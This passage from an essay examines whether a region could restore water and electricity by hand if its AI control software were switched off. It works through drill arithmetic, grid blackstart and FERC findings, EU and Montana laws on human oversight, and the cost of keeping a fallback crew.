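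That tests the ability to replace, under fairly easy conditions. It barely tests the ability to restore, because nobody has to do the AI's work by hand. A developer that still has older models and human engineers has not tested full dependence, however long its pause lasts. One company's pause also cannot show that people could stop AI everywhere. The MIRI essay notes that nothing like a general off switch exists, and that it is unclear what would happen if a US president ordered every AI laboratory to shut down tomorrow.

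A real test for the region would be to turn off every AI system at once, including the old versions, the rival's, and the one the engineers use to find faults, and see whether people could keep the water running for longer than the tanks last.

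## How can a way back be tested and kept open?

Turning off every AI system at once would be a reckless first test, because a region that failed it would be left with dry taps. The officials can rule out many plans on paper first. To have the ability to restore a service, people must meet two conditions:

time needed to restore a minimum service by hand < time people can do without it

service restored by hand ≥ what people need to stay alive

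The second condition has to hold for as long as the automated system stays off.

### Four days or forty

Take 15 litres of water per person per day as the minimum, a tenth of normal use. The tanks hold four days' normal supply. Here are three invented crews:

| Crew | Time to start | Water per person per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 days | 15 litres | Passes |
| B | 6 days | 30 litres | Enough water, but two days late |
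| C | 1 day | 3 litres | In time, but too little water |

Crew B arrives too late only if people keep using water as usual, since a daily ration of 15 litres per person would make the tanks last forty days. Each day of normal use before rationing starts takes 150 litres per person, or ten days' rations, so the water runs out nine days sooner. If officials hesitate for two days, the water still lasts 22 days, which is more than enough time for crew B. Rehearsing the announcement of a ration might therefore help the region more than finding a faster crew.

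Crew C fails the test but is still useful. If it supplies 3 litres of each person's ration, the tanks need to supply only the other 12 and last nearly fifty days instead of forty.

The results change if the software has poisoned the tanks. People may then have only two days of bottled water, so crew A is too late and only crew C starts in time. The officials need to repeat the test for each serious fault they can think of.

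They also shouldn't rely on an average. A crew that took 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 and 5 days in five drills would average 3.4 days, which is within a four-day limit, even though it missed that limit in one of the drills.

### Each waits for the other

How long people can manage without electricity varies more from person to person. Suppose a patient at home has a breathing machine with an eight-hour battery, the hospital has generator fuel for three days, and most households could manage for several days in mild weather. If a crew needs two days to restore a tenth of the normal supply, the power will return in time for the hospital but forty hours too late for the patient. The region could make the crew six times faster or send an ambulance for the patient on the first afternoon.

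Recovery is harder if water and electricity both stop. Suppose the water crew can start the pumps in one day if it has electricity, and the electricity crew can restart the power station in two days if it has water for the boilers. Each crew would pass a separate drill, because the other service would be running. If both services were off, neither crew could restart its own, because each would be waiting for the other.

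A diesel generator at one pumping station would solve this. The pumps could start on day one and the power station on day three, as long as the generator had fuel for the two days in between. If it had fuel for only a day and a half, the pumps would stop and the boilers would run dry.

Grid operators similarly keep "blackstart" generators, which can start without electricity from the grid, so that they can restart it after a blackout. According to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*, US investigators found that some of the nine utilities they studied had fewer of these generators than a decade earlier, but judged that the utilities still had enough. The region should try at least one drill without either service, perhaps with one pumping station and one generator cut off from everything else.

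### Disconnecting things to learn

Near the end of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner proposes a way to find dependences that nobody knows about, which arithmetic can't reveal. He calls it epistemological Luddism, after the Luddites who smashed textile machinery. He wants people to disconnect a technology temporarily to find out what it does for them and to them. He rules out sledgehammers and anything that would endanger life or safety.

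Winner proposes that people agree in advance to give up some device or system for a while. He expects them to go through something like an addict's withdrawal, and wants them to record the discomforts and "needs" that emerge. Then they would decide whether to take the technology back, and on what terms. He suggests the car, the television and the telephone as good subjects. He also thinks people who want to reform a factory, a school or a public agency could temporarily disconnect important links in it, and he accepts that the likely result is "some variety of chaos and confusion".

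Winner has since tried this on a small scale. In a 2020 interview quoted by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, he says he has asked students to go one week without a technology they depend on and write down what happens. He describes the experiment as a modest test to try before anyone redesigns a whole society.

A student who gives up a phone for a week has agreed to do so and can borrow one in an emergency. A water board could never get every resident to agree to a test like this, and some residents are in hospital. But it could run one district by hand for a weekend, with full tanks, plenty of notice and the software ready to take over. It might then learn that the hospital had removed its rooftop tank, which the pump crew would have had no reason to know. Winner is more interested in such discoveries than in the machinery itself.

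He thinks the most significant experiments need no action, because people could simply refuse to repair systems that break down. This is his boldest suggestion, and it is much harder to defend. His examples of systems that society keeps propping up include centralised water supply and power. Letting a motorway crumble might teach a city something about its traffic. But people who let a pumping station fail can't end the experiment after a weekend, and it would hurt residents who never agreed to it. That seems to break his own rule about safety.

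### Grid operators without their screens

A drill has a narrower purpose than Winner's experiments. It assumes that people will want the automated system back, and tests whether they can manage until it returns. The best evidence on such drills comes from electricity companies. A cyber-attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 showed that operators might have to recover from a blackout without their control computers. Staff of the US energy regulator FERC (2017), working with the organisation that oversees grid reliability, examined whether eight American grid organisations could do this.

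The computers show operators the state of the network and let them work distant switches from a control room. All eight organisations said they could carry out their restoration plans without these computers. They would send people to substations to read the meters and work the switches, and direct them by telephone or radio. The blackstart generators could also start without the central computers.

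However, they expected the work to take longer and need more people. They would also depend much more on talking to one another, and they worried that a large emergency would overload the mobile phone network and leave too little capacity for satellite calls. Substation batteries also run down while crews are on their way, so the study recommends backup power that lasts longer than the usual batteries.

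The organisations also had a sensible plan for restoring power before they had found the cause of an attack. They might restore the grid as several separate islands and delay joining them, so that another attack would black out only one island. The region cannot do this because it has one switch for everything.

Most of the eight had never practised restoring the grid without these computers. The few that had done so by 2016 identified improvements of the kind that can save an hour at every substation. They concluded that crews sent to substations should have security escorts, and that staff who normally did other jobs needed regular training in taking readings. They also improved their forms for recording those readings after practising with them.

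We should be cautious about the confident answers because the investigators looked for organisations they considered competent, all eight volunteered, and most were describing something they had not tried. FERC also published no restoration times, so nobody can compare the answers with how long people could go without electricity. The study shows that experienced operators think they can still run a grid from its substations, but those operators have the field staff to do it, and the region has none.

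NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), an industry document, calls operation after a total loss of control systems a "Spare Tire" approach. The name also suits a reserve crew, which can keep a system running for a short time, but only if someone has checked beforehand that the crew can do the job.

### Which ability does the law protect?

Governments could require such checks, but they have mostly protected other abilities. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The rule protects the ability to stop a system and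 some of the ability to steer it, but it doesn't require anybody to be able to run the service afterwards.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rule for high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the act's list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The amendments exempt systems already on the market until somebody significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

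Even then, the rule may not cover software like the region's. In water, gas, heating and electricity, the act counts AI as high-risk when it is a "safety component". The European Union's *Recital 55* describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". The region's pumps can't run without their software, so that software may not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. A water company might therefore need a stop button for AI that detects fires but not for AI that doses the water.

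As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) came closer to protecting the way back. It would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time." They would also have had to review and test a fallback every year to make sure they could continue operating without the AI.

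The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, then requested an amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in its title with "a risk management policy". The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which still lists it as "requiring shutdowns". The enacted text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires neither a shutdown capability nor a return to human control. After deploying the system, the company or agency using the AI must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts.

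The act may make it harder to require a crew. It allows restrictions on the private use of computers only where they are necessary and narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest". The original bill listed returning infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the enacted version lists developing a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so a county could still argue that a private water company must keep operators for safety, but it could not cite human control as a listed interest, which would have been its easiest argument.

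The Digital Operational Resilience Act (European Union, 2022) requires banks and other financial firms to be able to leave a contract with a technology supplier without disrupting their business or harming their service to clients. They must identify alternatives, write exit plans, and test and review those plans. If the region's water board had a similar duty, it would have to know how to leave its contractor, but it could still meet the duty without having staff who can operate the valves.

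US grid rules protect restoration more directly. According to FERC, transmission operators must have a plan for restarting the grid with blackstart generators after a shutdown. But FERC only recommended, and did not require, that they practise the plan without the control computers.

| Rule | Ability it protects |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Stop, and partly steer |
| Montana's bill as introduced | Stop and restore |
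| Montana's act as passed | None directly |
| EU rules for financial firms | Replace |
| US rules for grid operators | Restore, though not necessarily without computers |

Montana's abandoned clause comes closest of these to the restoration test, and a legislature could improve it by specifying an amount and a deadline. "A reasonable amount of time" could mean a day or a year, and a company could claim to be continuing operations while delivering very little water. A rule for the region might require 15 litres of water per person per day within three days, and an annual drill to show that this can be done.

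### What is a way back worth?

Whether such a rule is worth its cost depends partly on how likely the automated system is to prove harmful. Suppose a fallback costs 3 over ten years. If the system proves harmful in that time, the region loses 50 without the fallback and 10 with it. Let p be the chance of harm. Then

expected loss without the fallback = 50p

expected loss with it = 3 + 10p

The fallback is worth keeping if 3 + 10p is less than 50p, that is, if p is greater than 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. If the chance of harm is 10 per cent, the region expects to lose 5 without the fallback and 4 with it. Nine times out of ten, though, it will have spent the 3 without needing the crew, and council members are likely to point this out.

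This calculation leaves out what the council might learn later. Economists use the term option value for the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the council thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 12 per cent, and that an inspection next year will reveal which. The average is 7 per cent, just below the threshold, so if the council has to decide permanently now, it should scrap the crew, because the expected loss is 3.5, compared with 3.7 for keeping the crew for the full ten years.

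But the council could pay 1 to keep the crew until the inspection, and then decide whether to pay the other 2. To keep the sums simple, assume that nothing goes wrong before then. If the chance turns out to be 2 per cent, the council dismisses the crew and faces an expected loss of 1. If it is 12 per cent, the council keeps the crew, pays 2 and expects to lose another 1.2. So

expected loss if the council waits = 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 3.2 = 3.1

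Waiting is better than either permanent decision, even though the average chance of harm is too low to justify a permanent crew. If the council keeps a crew now, it can still dismiss it next year, but it can't easily rebuild a crew it has dismissed. It would have much less reason to wait if it could hire experienced operators at a week's notice.

In the ten-year example with a 10 per cent chance of harm, drills can determine whether a crew is worth its cost. If an untested crew would succeed only half the time, it saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 on average, less than the 3 it costs. If drills cost another 0.5 and raise the crew's chance of success to 90 per cent, the average saving is 3.6 and the total cost is 3.5. A region in this position should either keep a crew and drill it or have no crew, because paying for a crew and never testing it is the worst of the three options.

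### Money, mistakes and cheaper rivals

This money could go to something else, such as a clinic, and sometimes it should. A region with good evidence that the chance of harm is 1 per cent shouldn't pay 3 for a fallback that saves 0.4 on average. But a crew that only has to supply the 15-litre minimum needs far fewer people than a full crew, so the fallback may be cheaper than it sounds.

Towns could also share a crew. If ten towns split the cost of 3, each pays 0.3, and the chance of harm needed to justify the expense falls to 0.75 per cent. This works well if their systems fail at different times, which is more likely if they use different software. If all ten use the same software and it fails everywhere at once, nine towns will have to wait while the crew works in the tenth.

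A more awkward objection is that practice itself does damage. Somebody who rarely turns valves may burst a main or let dirty water into the pipes, and if the computer is already running the supply well, the drill brings no immediate benefit. Suppose each drill has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs 20. Ten annual drills then add 2 to the expected cost, and the fallback is worth its cost only if the chance of harm is above 12.5 per cent. Drilling every other year lowers that threshold to 10 per cent, though the crew would presumably be less practised.

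Crews can make many of their mistakes in training, where they do no harm. Most grid operators train on simulators that have the same computer tools they use every day. FERC suggests running an exercise without the simulator's remote controls while support staff enter each manual step, to see whether the step would have worked. One organisation had made videos of particular substations for staff who don't normally work there. But a simulator can't reveal that a real valve has rusted shut. Somebody has to turn the valve, preferably in a mild week with the tanks full. An accident during this test is much easier to deal with than the same accident in an emergency, because the software can take over again.

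The last objection is that whoever keeps a fallback will lose business to someone who doesn't. If two contractors are equally good but one includes a fallback crew, it might have to bid 100 where its rival bids 97. A council that looks only at price will choose the rival, and after a few such contracts no bidder will offer a crew. Contractors can't fix this by being more conscientious, because those who keep a crew will be outbid.

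The council can fix it by requiring every bidder to include a crew, or by employing the crew itself and leaving it out of the bids. This works less well for a business that competes across borders, such as a port, because shippers can move to a cheaper port in a country with no such rule. Ports would need an agreement between governments, or customers who care enough about a long stoppage to pay a little more. Water is easier because a water board has no such rivals, and the council can add the crew's cost to residents' bills.
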